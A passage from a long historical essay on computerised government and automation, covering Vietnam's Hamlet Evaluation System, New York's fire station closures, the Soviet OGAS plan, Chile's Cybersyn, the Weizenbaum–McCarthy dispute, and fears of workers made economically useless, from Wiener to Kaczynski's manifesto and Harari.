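| E | 1 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

Each number in the last column is the chance of a "yes" divided by 2.5, the sum of all five chances. Multiplying each of these probabilities by its points and adding the results gives 3.8, which the computer rounded to 4, a B. It did this for nineteen groups of questions and combined the rounded results into one grade.

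The arithmetic was sound, but people had to supply the chances in the third column, and the designers got some of them by sending a questionnaire to officers in the field. In an early draft of their study of the system, Dell and Querubin (2016) report that the officers' answers varied widely and often did not add up to one, as probabilities must. John Penquite, who designed the system, concluded, "There are no experts." His team threw out the most extreme answers and averaged the rest.

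From 1970, air commanders considered each hamlet's grade, among other factors, when they planned bombing. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) measured the effect of the grades by comparing hamlets with scores just below and just above a rounding threshold. A hamlet at 4.49 and one at 4.51 were practically alike, but the computer gave the first a B and the second an A. The share of the following months with air or artillery strikes near houses was 5.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below a threshold than for those just above it, against an average of 28%. There was no such difference in 1969, when the computer calculated the grades but nobody sent them to the planners.

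The bombing made the hamlets less secure. Going from no strikes to the average number raised the probability that a local guerrilla squad was present by 27 percentage points, compared with an overall average of 38%. It also reduced the chance that the government could collect taxes and that children had access to a primary school. The damage then lowered the hamlet's next grade, which made further bombing more likely, so the feedback worsened the insecurity rather than correcting it.

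Even perfectly accurate grades would have directed bombers to the least secure hamlets, and the bombing would still have made them less secure. The commanders needed to check whether hamlets improved after a strike, and the system's own tapes held the data to do so. According to Hunt's *New Directions*, the Nixon White House considered the system's findings vague and ambiguous, but the monthly reports continued until 1973.

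### Closing fire stations in New York

New York's fire department had a clearer goal. It handled 66,000 incidents in 1956 and more than 200,000 in 1970, and one company in the Bronx was answering about one call an hour. In 1968 the city began working with RAND researchers, who soon had their own New York City–RAND Institute, to decide how many fire companies it needed and where to put them.

The researchers had no good measure of the damage caused by a minute's delay, so they relied on travel time. They assumed that on a short run an engine speeds up for half the distance and slows down for the other half. With acceleration *a*, a run of distance *D* then takes 2√(*D*/*a*). On longer runs, the engine also cruises at a steady speed. *Determining relation between fire engine travel times and travel distances* (1975) reports that a field experiment in the city confirmed the formula, and that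 traffic and the hour of day had only minor effects. Critics later ridiculed the finding about traffic.

To estimate distances for a whole district, the researchers used a rule that the average run grows with the square root of the area per available company. RAND's *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times* (1974) also accounts for how often alarms come in and how long each keeps companies busy. The square-root rule has an awkward consequence for crowded neighbourhoods. In an invented example, the average run in miles is 0.6 times the square root of the area in square miles per available company.

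| District | Average run before closing one company | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 square miles, 4 companies, all free | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.13 |
| 2 square miles, 8 companies, all free | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| 2 square miles, 8 companies, 4 out at fires | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.07 |

Judged by added travel distance, closing a company seems to do the least harm in the crowded district, because the stations there are close together. If half of the district's companies are usually out at fires, the added distance is about three times as large, though still smaller than in the spread-out district. But a few hundredths of a mile of extra travel is only a small part of what the crowded district loses. It also has one company fewer to send to a second fire, and its remaining crews are more tired.

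The fire department used both computer predictions and the judgment of senior chiefs to choose which stations to close. The journalist Joe Flood writes in *Why the Bronx Burned in the 1970s* that the department listed the companies that went on the fewest runs and whose closure would add least to predicted response times. Senior chiefs then took off the list any company whose importance the data didn't show, such as one near a large hospital or natural gas tanks. According to *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies*, in November 1972 the city disbanded six of its 375 companies, moved seven others and began sending fewer companies to alarms that seemed less serious.

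The city made more cuts as it ran out of money. According to Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, two of the plan's main critics, it cut 35 companies between 1972 and 1975, generally in areas with many fires, and put smaller crews on the engines from 1975 (cited in Fire Engineering, 2012). Over the decade, fire and abandonment destroyed whole blocks of the South Bronx. In *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* (2017), Wallace and Wallace blame the fires in large part on the institute's recommendations.

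The closures cannot have started the epidemic of fires, because incidents had more than tripled before the first closure. Landlords were already abandoning buildings, and banks were refusing to lend in these neighbourhoods. The cuts may well have made the fires worse, but New York had no accident of rounding that would let anyone separate their effect from that of the neighbourhoods' other problems.

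In 1976 Roger Starr, who had been running New York's housing administration, publicly defended "planned shrinkage", the withdrawal of services from the worst-off neighbourhoods so that their residents would leave. He argued that the city had once turned peasants into industrial workers and no longer had industrial jobs for them. Starr thus based a policy proposal on the claim that some people are superfluous, but he did so after most of the closures, and the proposal did not come from a computer model.

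### Why Soviet ministries did not want a network

The Soviet Union's planned economy might seem a natural fit for Dubarle's governing machine. In 1959 Anatoly Kitov, an army engineer, proposed linking computers in large factories and government agencies into one system for managing the economy. He never won Khrushchev's support (*A lost cyber utopia*, 2020). From 1962 Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, developed a larger plan, later known by its Russian initials, OGAS.

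Glushkov wanted a main computer centre in Moscow, about 200 centres in other large cities and up to 20,000 local ones in factories and offices. The network would collect figures on supplies, output and labour as they changed, so that planners could correct a plan before a shortage spread. He estimated that under existing methods, planning would occupy the whole adult population by 1980. In the BBC's *Why the forgotten Soviet internet was doomed from the start* (2016), the historian Benjamin Peters describes the design as decentralised but hierarchical, because users could reach the network from many places but authority came from above.

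The network threatened people who relied on controlling information. Factory managers hid reserves of material and understated what they could produce, because a good year would bring them a higher target. Ministries misled the planners in much the same way. The Central Statistical Administration and the state planning committee each wanted to control the new system. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, did not want to pay for a project that would strengthen a rival office. Glushkov later said that Garbuzov also warned the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, that the Party leadership would use the network to check how well he managed the economy.

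On 1 October 1970 the Politburo refused to fund the full network and approved only a reduced programme. Ministries then built hundreds of their own computer systems, many of which could not exchange data. Peters blames unregulated competition between self-interested institutions, and remarks that in this case "the socialists behaved like capitalists". In *A lost cyber utopia*, the historian Slava Gerovitch says the difficulty was that the cyberneticians wanted to reform the government with a tool whose uses the government would define.

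A review in Times Higher Education, *How Not to Network a Nation*, puts more weight on the technology and contrasts the rigid Soviet design with the flexible Arpanet, which began in the United States in 1969. The equipment would certainly have caused trouble, but the Politburo made its decision before enough of the network had been built for it to fail for that reason. Dubarle had imagined the state as a single player who could see the whole board, but the Soviet state consisted of many players who hid information from one another, and most of them were better off without the network.

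### Cybersyn and the autonomy of factories

In July 1971 Fernando Flores, a young engineer in Salvador Allende's new socialist government, invited the British consultant Stafford Beer to Chile. Flores told Beer that he could now apply his ideas about management on a national scale (Medina, 2012, *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*). The government was taking over factories faster than it could find people to run them, and it needed to know what was happening in them.

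Beer and a Chilean team designed Project Cybersyn in four parts. A network of telex machines, which send typed messages over wires, connected the factories with Santiago. A statistics program checked the factories' figures for signs of trouble, and an economic simulator was supposed to show the effects of different policies. In the operations room, seven people in swivel chairs could discuss the results shown on wall screens. The project had access to one large computer.

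The team chose about ten or twelve indicators for each factory, such as stocks of raw material, energy use and the share of workers absent, which they took as a sign of discontent. Every day, someone at the factory sent the figures by telex. The program compared them with recent values and estimated whether a change was random, a brief disturbance or the start of a trend.

Beer said this design protected the factories' autonomy. If output at a cement works fell, the program would alert the works first and give its managers a fixed time to solve the problem. If they failed, it would alert the committee above them and, after another delay, the next level up. The government would therefore see a few figures from each factory and intervene only when a problem persisted. Beer also wanted workers to help build the models of their own factories, because they knew the factories best.

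The network was first seriously tested in October 1972, when some 40,000 truck owners went on strike against the government and other businesses joined them. Officials used the telex network to find out which roads were open, where goods were short and which trucks were still available. They sent about 2,000 messages a day and kept essential supplies moving with a few hundred trucks. The strike ended after almost four weeks, when Allende brought military officers into his cabinet. The telexes helped him hold out that long, but the computer contributed very little, because people read the messages and decided what to do.

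Medina (2011), who wrote the fullest history of the project, found evidence both for and against Beer's claim about autonomy. In its favour, the team designed the system to notify the factory first and kept the number of indicators small. Beer repeatedly argued in writing for worker participation. The government never used the system to impose detailed production orders from Santiago, though it had little time to do so.

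However, the engineers who visited the factories usually talked to managers and technical staff. Workers seldom helped to build the models, and many never knew that the system existed. The designers gave the operations room large buttons instead of keyboards because they expected its users to be men who could not type, and they did not want a secretary between these men and the screens. The protection also depended on the government, which could have tightened its control by shortening or removing the delay before an alert moved up, without changing the telex lines or the indicators.

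Reason's *Katherine Mangu-Ward on Chile's Socialist Cybernetics* (2012) describes the project as a way for powerful men to control production, labour and transport in real time. That description is too harsh on Beer's intentions and exaggerates what the system could do. In *Designing freedom, regulating a nation* (2006), Medina reports that by May 1973 the team had brought about 27% of the nationalised firms into the system to some degree. These firms earned half of the sector's revenue. The operations room remained a prototype. On 11 September 1973 the armed forces overthrew Allende, who died in the presidential palace, and the project ended with his government.

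### Knowledge that never reaches the centre

The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek had argued long before these projects that no central planner could know enough to run an economy. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) wrote that a planner with all the data on resources and wants could work out the best use of each resource by logic, so the mathematics was not the obstacle. But nobody ever has all these data, because they exist only as scattered and often contradictory pieces in many people's heads.

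Much of this knowledge is about a particular time and place. A shipping agent may know that a freighter is leaving half empty tomorrow, but the ship will have sailed by the time this reaches the capital as a statistic. Hayek thought prices solved the problem by passing on only what people need to know. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive, and thousands of users save tin without learning why. People also differ in what they want, so the knowledge includes what Hayek called "ends whose relative importance only these individuals know".

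The Polish economist Oskar Lange, who had defended planning against Hayek in the 1930s, replied in an essay published in 1967 that a computer could now solve the equations for a planned economy in less than a second. This missed Hayek's point, because a planner with a faster computer would still lack local knowledge, such as which freighter has empty space. Dubarle had a different worry about forecasts. He thought people would change their behaviour even if the state had all the facts.

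The Vietnam case supports Hayek best. The villagers knew things about their hamlets that hardly affected the advisers' grades, and the 169 questions could cover only what somebody in an office had thought of. But prices would not have helped, because no market could reveal which side a village hoped would win. In New York, the department collected some of the dispersed knowledge by asking the local chiefs, who knew about the hospital and the gas tanks.

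The Politburo stopped OGAS before it could gather any information, so it is weaker evidence for Hayek's argument than his admirers often suppose. The managers' hidden reserves were also a different problem, because managers could have reported what they knew but had good reasons not to. People in private firms hide things from head office too. In Chile, the telex network moved scattered knowledge about roads and trucks quickly and without using prices. A government can therefore do some of what Hayek expected of the market, at least for a month and with one urgent aim that most of the people on the network share. That month is not evidence that twelve indicators could guide an economy in which people want different things.

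### Weizenbaum's limits and McCarthy's reply

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* that some decisions should stay with people even if a computer could gather the knowledge to make them well. In 1966 he had published ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's sentences into questions. To his dismay, people confided in it, and some psychiatrists thought such programs might treat patients.

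Weizenbaum distinguished deciding, which a program does by applying rules to data, from choosing, which a person does by judgement. He was willing to assume that programs might one day decide very skilfully. But judgement draws on having a body, growing up among other people and knowing that one will die. He thought a judge or a therapist owes people that kind of understanding, and that a machine without it should not fill either role. He was therefore asking what computers ought to do, a question that the limits of their ability could not settle. The St Andrews lecture slides *Computer Power and Human Reason* likewise say that he did not attack the possibility of AI.

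He also warned about programs that nobody understands. Many programmers work on a large system for years, and after they leave, their successors add to it but don't dare change its foundations. Its users then have to accept results that nobody can justify. He also thought responsibility disappears in such systems, because the officer blames the computer and the programmer says he only wrote his part.

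Weizenbaum used Vietnam as one of his main examples, writing that officers with no idea of what went on inside their computers effectively let them choose which hamlets to bomb. Dell and Querubin's results show that he was partly right. A rounding error could get a village bombed, though commanders also weighed other information and would have bombed many of the same places anyway. His explanation fits less well, because the program was simple enough for Dell and Querubin to reproduce its rounded grades more than forty years later. The people who supplied the answers did not understand it because the probabilities were secret, and publishing a table would have solved that problem.

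Weizenbaum also gave the example of some American scientists who wanted to stop the bombing during the war but did not think a moral objection would be enough. They proposed replacing it with a barrier, including large numbers of landmines, that would serve the same purpose. Although this example involved no decision by a computer, Weizenbaum saw it as the "imperialism of instrumental reason", since even opponents of the bombing felt they had to offer a more efficient method.

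John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence in the 1950s, reviewed Weizenbaum's book under the title "An Unreasonable Book". He called it moralistic and incoherent, and grouped it with the work of Ellul and Mumford as an attack on science. He complained that Weizenbaum had ruled out certain uses of computers without giving a clear test for which ones. McCarthy saw no reason to forbid a program that helped psychiatric patients just because its inventor found the idea repulsive. He warned that moralising both vehemently and vaguely invites authoritarian abuse, because someone has to decide what is forbidden.

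Weizenbaum (1976) replied that McCarthy had misread him. He denied that the book's main claim was that computers could never reason as well as people. If it had a main point, he wrote, it was that no single way of seeing the world is enough, whether science, religion or the computer metaphor. McCarthy had also suggested that a struggle over academic jobs at MIT lay behind the book, and Weizenbaum called this suggestion "bizarre and absurd".

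Other AI researchers were more divided. Benjamin Kuipers (1976) wrote to McCarthy from MIT, praising his review, but thought harsh and sometimes shrill accusations were obscuring important concerns. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, welcomed the challenge to sharpen moral criteria.

McCarthy's demand for a test was fair, and Weizenbaum never quite met it. "Requires judgement" is too broad, because a fire chief uses judgement and might still welcome a good estimate of travel times. But McCarthy's own standard, whether the program helps, only works if someone checks the results and has the power to withdraw the program. Unlike a patient who gets worse and can complain to a doctor, the villagers under the bombing had no one to complain to, and for them responsibility was lost however well the machine reasoned.

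### The machine, the measure or the institution

One way to find out what failed is to imagine replacing one part of each project at a time.

| Project | With a better computer | With a better measure | With different institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlet Evaluation System | The same grades, sooner | Fairer grades, but the least secure hamlets still bombed | Commanders who stopped when bombing lowered the grades |
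| New York fire model | The same closures | More weight on busy companies | More money, or cuts shared more evenly |
| OGAS | Still no funding | Still no funding | Perhaps a working network |
| Cybersyn | Faster reports | Better warnings | Workers involved in the design, but still a coup |

The computer was not the main cause of failure in any of these attempts. In Vietnam, the measure left out the villagers' view, but the larger failure was institutional: commanders kept acting on the grade without asking how their actions affected it. New York's measure made crowded neighbourhoods look well supplied, and the city, short of money, had strong reasons to believe it. Soviet institutions stopped OGAS before it produced any measure that could be wrong. The coup ended Cybersyn, which had already failed to give workers the role Beer had promised them.

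These cases support the subordination claim, though the process was less mechanical than the fear of a governing machine suggests. Officials in Vietnam and New York gave less weight to what the measures left out, but they could have reversed this at any time. Of the three possible judges, people in the hamlets and the South Bronx faced an office procedure that suited those in charge.

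## The fear that people will have no economic use (1948–2017)

In 1976 Roger Starr proposed "planned shrinkage" for New York's poorest districts, arguing that the city had run out of industrial jobs for the people who lived there. Other writers had been predicting for almost thirty years that computers would leave most people without jobs. Their prediction is about work and wages, so it can be tested against employment figures. How rulers would treat people who had no economic use is a separate question, though the most quoted statement of the fear moves from the prediction to this question within a single sentence.

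### Wiener's steam shovel

Wiener raised the subject in the introduction to *Cybernetics*, which he finished in November 1947. He thought engineers could build a factory without workers as soon as somebody put as much effort into it as wartime governments had put into radar. He compared the effect to that of the first industrial revolution, which had devalued the human arm. An American labourer with a pick and shovel could not live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel. Computers would devalue the brain in the same way, at least for simple and routine decisions. Skilled scientists and administrators might keep their place, as some skilled carpenters and dressmakers had, but the average person would have "nothing to sell that it is worth anyone's money to buy".

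This argument is about prices. If a machine costs $10 an hour and digs as much as fifty men, an employer will pay a man at most 20 cents an hour to dig. A man who needs 40 cents an hour to live cannot make a living that way. But the machine may outperform him by less in other kinds of work.

| Work | People one machine replaces | Highest hourly wage if the machine costs $10 an hour | If it costs $1 an hour |
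|---|---|---|---|
| Digging | 50 | $0.20 | $0.02 |
| Bookkeeping | 20 | $0.50 | $0.05 |
| Nursing | 4 | $2.50 | $0.25 |

When machines cost $10 an hour, the digger can live well as a nurse if he can learn nursing. Economists call this comparative advantage. Even if machines are better than a person at everything, their advantage is smallest in some kind of work, and while machines are scarce, their owners profit by leaving that work to him. When machines cost $1 an hour, nursing is still his best choice, but it pays only 25 cents an hour. Comparative advantage therefore means that he can find work at some wage, but Wiener's point was that he may not be able to live on it. This would happen to most people only if machines were very cheap and good at nearly everything.

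Pay has collapsed across whole trades. A handloom weaver in Bolton, in the north of England, earned about 25 shillings a week in 1800 and less than 6 by 1830, when power looms were spreading. Weavers kept working for as long as anyone would hire them, for pay that barely fed them. Yet total employment in Britain kept growing, and many weavers' children found work in mills and on the railways.

Wiener also compared the new machines to slaves, and argued that anyone who competes with slave labour has to accept its conditions. He did not think engineers could suppress the technology, because that would only leave it to the most irresponsible and venal among them. His answer was a society based on "human values other than buying or selling", which he expected to take a good deal of planning and struggle. He took the problem to one or two leading people in the CIO, an American federation of industrial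 unions. They listened sympathetically but could do nothing, and he concluded that union officials knew a great deal about wage disputes but very little about the larger questions on which the future of labour depended.

Wiener made a more specific proposal in August 1949, in a letter to Walter Reuther, the president of the car workers' union. A large corporation had asked Wiener for advice on automatic control, and he had refused. He suggested that the unions might enter the business first, so that the profits from the machines would go to an organisation that worked for labour. The digger would then live on his share of what the machine earned, even if his wage did not rise.

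In 1950 Wiener predicted that automation would cause unemployment so severe that the Depression would seem "a pleasant joke", and he expected the new machines to take ten to twenty years to become established. Over the next twenty years, the yearly unemployment rate in the United States never reached 7%, compared with about 25% in 1933.

Kurt Vonnegut, who had worked in public relations at General Electric, based his novel *Player Piano* (1952) on the idea, which one character credits to Wiener. A computer called EPICAC plans the country's production, and engineers and managers run the factories. Anyone whose test scores are too low must join the army or a public works corps that mends roads. These people have houses, washing machines and insurance, but nothing to do that matters. A visiting foreign ruler wants somebody to ask EPICAC what people are for. A revolt destroys many of the machines,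 but the rebels start repairing them for fun before it is over.

### The Triple Revolution and the automation commission

In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of some thirty American scientists, economists and activists that included the chemist Linus Pauling, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum. The committee named three revolutions, in weapons, in human rights and in "cybernation", a recent word for combining computers with self-regulating machines. It was mainly concerned with cybernation.

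The committee argued that most Americans acquired the right to consume through their jobs. Machines were now producing more with fewer workers, and displaced workers had only small benefits to live on. Because these workers could not buy what the factories were able to make, the factories ran below capacity and laid off more people. In the committee's view, the country's main economic problem was how to distribute its wealth, and higher output would not solve it. The committee wanted the government to give everyone an adequate income as a right, whether or not they worked.

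*The Triple Revolution* (Agger, Armstrong and colleagues, 1964) reported that unemployment had been at or above 5.5% throughout the decade and was about 30% among Black teenagers. It estimated that more than 8 million people wanted work and had none, twice the official number, which left out the many who had stopped looking. It credited private industry's own efforts with only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962. The covering letter predicted "unprecedented economic and social disorder" unless the country adopted policies like those the paper proposed.

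Some on the left thought the proposal too mild. Monthly Review's *Beyond Automation* (1964) accepted the analysis but held that capitalism could not resolve the paradox, since it made incomes depend on jobs while also eliminating jobs. Commentary's *Automation and the State*, by the economist Ben Seligman, attacked the more orthodox hope that growth would absorb the unemployed. He wrote that output had grown by as much as 6% a year without producing jobs for the young, the unskilled and the displaced. Car making and steel were mature industries that could meet any likely rise in sales with fewer workers.

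Congress set up a commission on automation in August 1964. The New York Review of Books said its task was to "exorcise the specter of technological unemployment". The commission's fourteen members included the economist Robert Solow, the sociologist Daniel Bell and Walter Reuther, to whom Wiener had written fifteen years earlier. The commission reported in February 1966. By then, unemployment had fallen to 3.8%, from 5.0% in August 1964 (Conversable Economist, 2014).

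*Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the report of the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, concluded that technology eliminates jobs but not work. The growth rate of employment roughly equals the growth rate of output minus that of output per worker. If each worker produces 3% more every year and the labour force grows by 1.5%, output has to grow by 4.5% to keep unemployment steady. If output grows by only 3.5%, employment rises by 0.5% and unemployment rises by about one percentage point a year. People will then blame the machines, but the government can close the gap by cutting taxes or spending more. The commission thought slow growth in demand explained most of the high unemployment since the mid-1950s.

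The next few years gave both sides a fairly clear test.

| What the committee expected in 1964 | What had happened by 1969 |
|---|---|
| No significant job creation by private employers, if cybernation spread to services | Private employers had added more than 9 million jobs |
| No substantial fall in Black unemployment | The rate for non-white workers had fallen from 10.8% in 1963 to 6.4%, still twice the white rate |
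| Productivity rising faster than before | Productivity growth had slowed |

The Vietnam War added to the military and space spending that, as the committee had pointed out in 1964, already propped up millions of jobs, and it took many young men into the army. But employment continued to grow for decades after the war ended, so the war alone does not explain why the committee was wrong. The committee's warning also did not prompt the large tax cut that proved it wrong, since Johnson had signed the cut a month before he received the memorandum.

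They were right about one trend, people giving up the search for work, but it was slow. About 3% of American men aged 25 to 54 were neither working nor looking for work in the mid-1960s, and by the 2020s the figure was about 11%. Economists disagree about how much of this rise is due to machines rather than to poor health, prison records or imports. Seligman was also right about the mature industries, which later shed millions of workers, but he underestimated how much the rest of the economy would grow.

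The two groups were closer on policy than on diagnosis. The commission recommended half a million public service jobs for people private employers did not hire, and it asked Congress to consider a minimum income. In 1969, President Nixon proposed one for families with children. The bill passed the House of Representatives but failed in the Senate.

### How a bomber's paragraph became famous

The phrase "useless burden" comes from Theodore Kaczynski, who taught mathematics at Berkeley before moving to a cabin in Montana. Between 1978 and 1995, he killed three people with bombs and injured 23 others, according to *Searching for Ecoterrorism* (Fleming, 2024). The dead were Hugh Scrutton, who owned a computer shop, Thomas Mosser, an advertising executive, and Gilbert Murray, who led a timber industry association.

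In 1995 Kaczynski threatened to intensify the killings unless newspapers printed his 35,000-word manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*. The FBI recommended printing it, hoping that a reader would identify the author. The Washington Post (1995) printed it on 19 September, sharing the cost with *The New York Times*. Kaczynski's brother recognised the ideas and the style, and the police arrested Kaczynski the following April. He died in prison in 2023.

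The inventor Ray Kurzweil quoted two pages of the manifesto in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), a mostly hopeful book about people merging with computers. Readers had to turn the page to learn who had written them. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, read them in an advance copy and began showing them to friends to see how they reacted. He reprinted the extract in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an article in the magazine *Wired*, and wrote that he "saw some merit in the reasoning". He also called the bombings murderous and, in his view, criminally insane. One of the bombs had badly injured his friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale. In a footnote, Joy quotes Gelernter, who called the newspapers' decision to publish the manifesto a tough call and said he would have told them not to, but was glad they had not asked him.

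### The two branches

The extract assumes that computer scientists build machines that "can do all things better than human beings can do them". People then either let the machines make all their own decisions or keep control of them.

In Kaczynski's first branch, people let machines make more of their decisions because the results are better, without anyone handing over power or any machine seizing it. Society grows more complicated until no human could make the necessary decisions intelligently. By then, people depend on the machines so heavily that switching them off "would amount to suicide". Kaczynski did not guess what the machines would then do with people.

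Dependence alone is not enough to produce this outcome. A patient who cannot perform surgery can still compare surgeons by how many of their patients survive. People who could not run an economy might likewise replace one machine with another that produced better results. They would lose that option if they could no longer tell good results from bad, or if all the available machines had the same faults. Kaczynski's argument requires at least one of these conditions, but he did not state either.

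The second branch contains the famous phrase. A "tiny elite" controls the large systems of machines, and because nobody needs human work any more, "the masses will be superfluous, a useless burden on the system". Three fates may follow:

- A ruthless elite may simply exterminate the mass of humanity.
- A humane elite may use propaganda or biological techniques to lower the birth rate until the masses die out.
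- An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" may look after everyone, with a wholesome hobby for each person and "treatment" for anyone who is dissatisfied. Psychologists or biologists would have to alter people to make such an empty life bearable, and they would then be like domestic animals.

Joy did not quote the paragraphs that followed, in which Kaczynski supposed that artificial intelligence fails and human work remains necessary. Machines would still take over the simpler tasks, leaving a growing surplus of less able workers, while employers demanded ever more of everyone else. He also imagined machines doing most of the important work while people shined one another's shoes and drove one another around in taxis, which he called a contemptible end for the human race. He could think of no better plausible future, and he wrote that "it would be better to dump the whole stinking system".

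These paragraphs show why Kaczynski wrote the extract. He wanted a revolution against technology, so he needed every scenario to end badly, including the one in which intelligent machines are never built. A reader who sees only the extract may take it for a forecast of what will happen if AI succeeds.

### From "not needed" to "removed"

Kaczynski gave a reason why the elite would not need the masses, but he did not explain why it would get rid of them. For that, he also needed to show that keeping them alive would require the elite to give up something it cared about, and that nothing would restrain the elite.

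Supporting people whose work is no longer needed might well cost little. Suppose a country produces 100 units of goods a year and needs 40 to support its people. Machines then take over all the work and raise output to 1,000. Support at the same level now takes 4% of output instead of 40%. Even Alfred Hoche, who called asylum patients "ballast existences" in 1920, admitted that a rich country could afford to care for them, and the elite Kaczynski described would be richer than any in history.

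The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Joy also quotes, gave a reason why the burden might grow. He argued that in a completely free market, robotic industries would compete for matter, energy and space, and would drive prices beyond human reach. In the example, the land and power that support people might produce 400 units if robots used them instead. By supporting everyone, the elite would then give up 400 units, though it would spend only 40. Moravec thought governments could keep people from being priced out, perhaps for a long while, by taxing the robot industries and supporting people "in high style".

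The decline of working horses is the nearest thing to a test of this fear. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s and about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and lorries had made most of them unnecessary. Farmers had nothing against horses, but stopped breeding them because a horse eats whether or not it works. In the 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses to warn that they might also become unnecessary. Unlike horses, people who have money, votes or shares in the companies that make the machines can object.

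Rich democracies spend a large part of their budgets on pensioners, who do not work either, but pensioners vote, and most workers expect to become pensioners one day. We can therefore infer little from their security about people who have lost political power as well as their jobs. In Kaczynski's scenario, the masses have no power, and their fate depends on whether the elite is ruthless, humane or soft-hearted. At most, being useless takes away their means of bargaining over how the elite treats them.

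The last of the three fates involves no killing, and it depends on a psychological claim. Kaczynski believed that people need to pursue goals that take real effort, which he called the "power process", and that hobbies are a poor substitute. A study of the Austrian village of Marienthal in the early 1930s gives him some support. After the village's only large factory closed, the sociologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues found that men with nothing to do walked more slowly and lost track of time. Loans from the workers' library fell by about half, although borrowing had become free.

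But the villagers were also poor, and their neighbours and the state still expected them to work. Many retired people have as much free time and are content with it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has pointed to ultra-Orthodox men in Israel who study scripture all their lives instead of taking jobs. They are poor, yet report high satisfaction with life. Kaczynski would have called their study a "surrogate activity", his term for an artificial goal that people pursue for lack of a real one. This label does not explain why the study satisfies them.

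### Where Kaczynski got his ideas

Sean Fleming, a political theorist at Nottingham, used the journals, drafts and letters that the FBI had taken from Kaczynski's cabin, along with his prison correspondence, to check what Kaczynski had actually read. Earlier writers had linked Kaczynski to environmentalists, anarchists or the German right, mostly because the ideas sounded similar.

| Idea in the manifesto | Main source, according to Fleming |
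|---|---|
| The critique of technology | Jacques Ellul |
| The power process and surrogate activities | The zoologist Desmond Morris and the psychologist Martin Seligman |
| "Oversocialization", the excessive training of people to obey social norms | Probably the biologist René Dubos |
| "Wild nature" | The historian Roderick Nash |

Kaczynski knew hardly anything of the German philosophers who had attacked calculating reason. He had heard of Heidegger and detested him. His views on human nature came from popular science, including the work of Seligman and Morris. Seligman was known for experiments in which dogs given electric shocks they could not escape later stopped trying to escape, even when they could. Morris compared city life to life in a zoo, an idea similar to the "domestic animals" of the famous extract.

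The first branch of the extract is close to Ellul, who thought people adopt the most efficient method without ever choosing where it leads. The fate of the masses who are kept alive follows from Kaczynski's psychological theory. The elite in the second branch does not fit Ellul well, because he thought rulers had no more control over technique than anyone else. The idea that machines would leave the masses without an economic use was widely known by 1995, since Wiener and the 1964 committee had both published versions of it. They proposed sharing out the proceeds of the machines, which Kaczynski considered only as something that soft-hearted liberals might do.

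In *The Unabomber's Ethics*, the philosopher Ole Martin Moen rejects Kaczynski's theory as a whole because it relies on implausible premises, but thinks some of Kaczynski's worries about technology deserve attention. A few readers have also taken his violence as a model. UnHerd quotes Fleming's description of a Mexican group that began sending bombs to scientists in April 2011.

### The reply to Joy

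Joy opened with the fear of uselessness but spent most of his article on the danger that robots, engineered organisms and tiny machines might copy themselves out of control, or that a single malicious person might release them. He wanted scientists to give up some lines of research. His article made the "useless burden" argument widely known but did not examine whether it was sound.

Within weeks, Brown and Duguid (2000), two researchers connected with Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto, answered Joy in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*. They accused him of "tunnel vision", meaning that he looked at technology without the society around it. In the 1950s, enthusiasts had expected a small nuclear plant in every home, but protesters, regulators, treaties and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl drastically slowed the spread of nuclear power. They argued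 that Joy saw nothing to restrain new technologies because he was looking for restraints in the technology itself.

They also mocked the habit of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", in which a forecaster sees the first steps and assumes the rest will be easy. *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001), a longer version, gives examples. In 1974 some experts still expected the United States to have about 4,000 nuclear power stations by the end of the century, but it ended up with about 100. Other forecasters thought the internet would free people to leave large organisations and work for themselves. But the number of self-employed Americans outside farming fell between 1994 and 1999, the first five-year decline since 1960.

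Part of their reply no longer holds. They wrote that robots could not learn in any significant way, and that computer science was about as far as ever from matching a five-year-old's common sense and language. Programs now learn, hold long conversations and write software. Joy predicted the machines' abilities more accurately, although he expected the advances to come first in robots, and they came first in language models.

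Brown and Duguid's argument about brakes does not depend on that mistake, and it is a good answer to anyone who infers a social outcome directly from a technical one. It is weaker against Kaczynski's second branch, where the danger comes from the people who control the machines. Those who slowed nuclear power could vote, sue and refuse to buy. Brown and Duguid assumed that people would keep such powers, but the fear of uselessness is partly a fear of losing them.

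Brown and Duguid also argued that a warning can prevent what it predicts. Malthus expected population growth to outrun the food supply, and in their view his alarm helped society avoid this. This is possible, but it makes failed forecasts hard to judge, because a forecaster can always say that people listened. The dates rule out that explanation for the 1964 memorandum.

### Harari's useless class

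Harari revived the fear for a much larger audience in *Homo Deus*, which came out in English in 2016 and in the United States in 2017. He predicted a "useless class" of people who would be unemployable as well as unemployed. When machines replaced muscle, people moved into work that needed their minds. Harari saw no law of nature guaranteeing a third kind of work once machines can do mental work too. New jobs might appear, but algorithms might also do them better than people. A cashier who loses her job at forty would have to retrain as something like a designer of virtual worlds, and perhaps retrain again ten years later.

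He also argued that modern states had looked after the masses partly because they needed workers and soldiers. Critics disliked the word "useless". He explained that he meant useless to the economic and political system, not in a moral sense, but the headline phrase became better known than his explanation.

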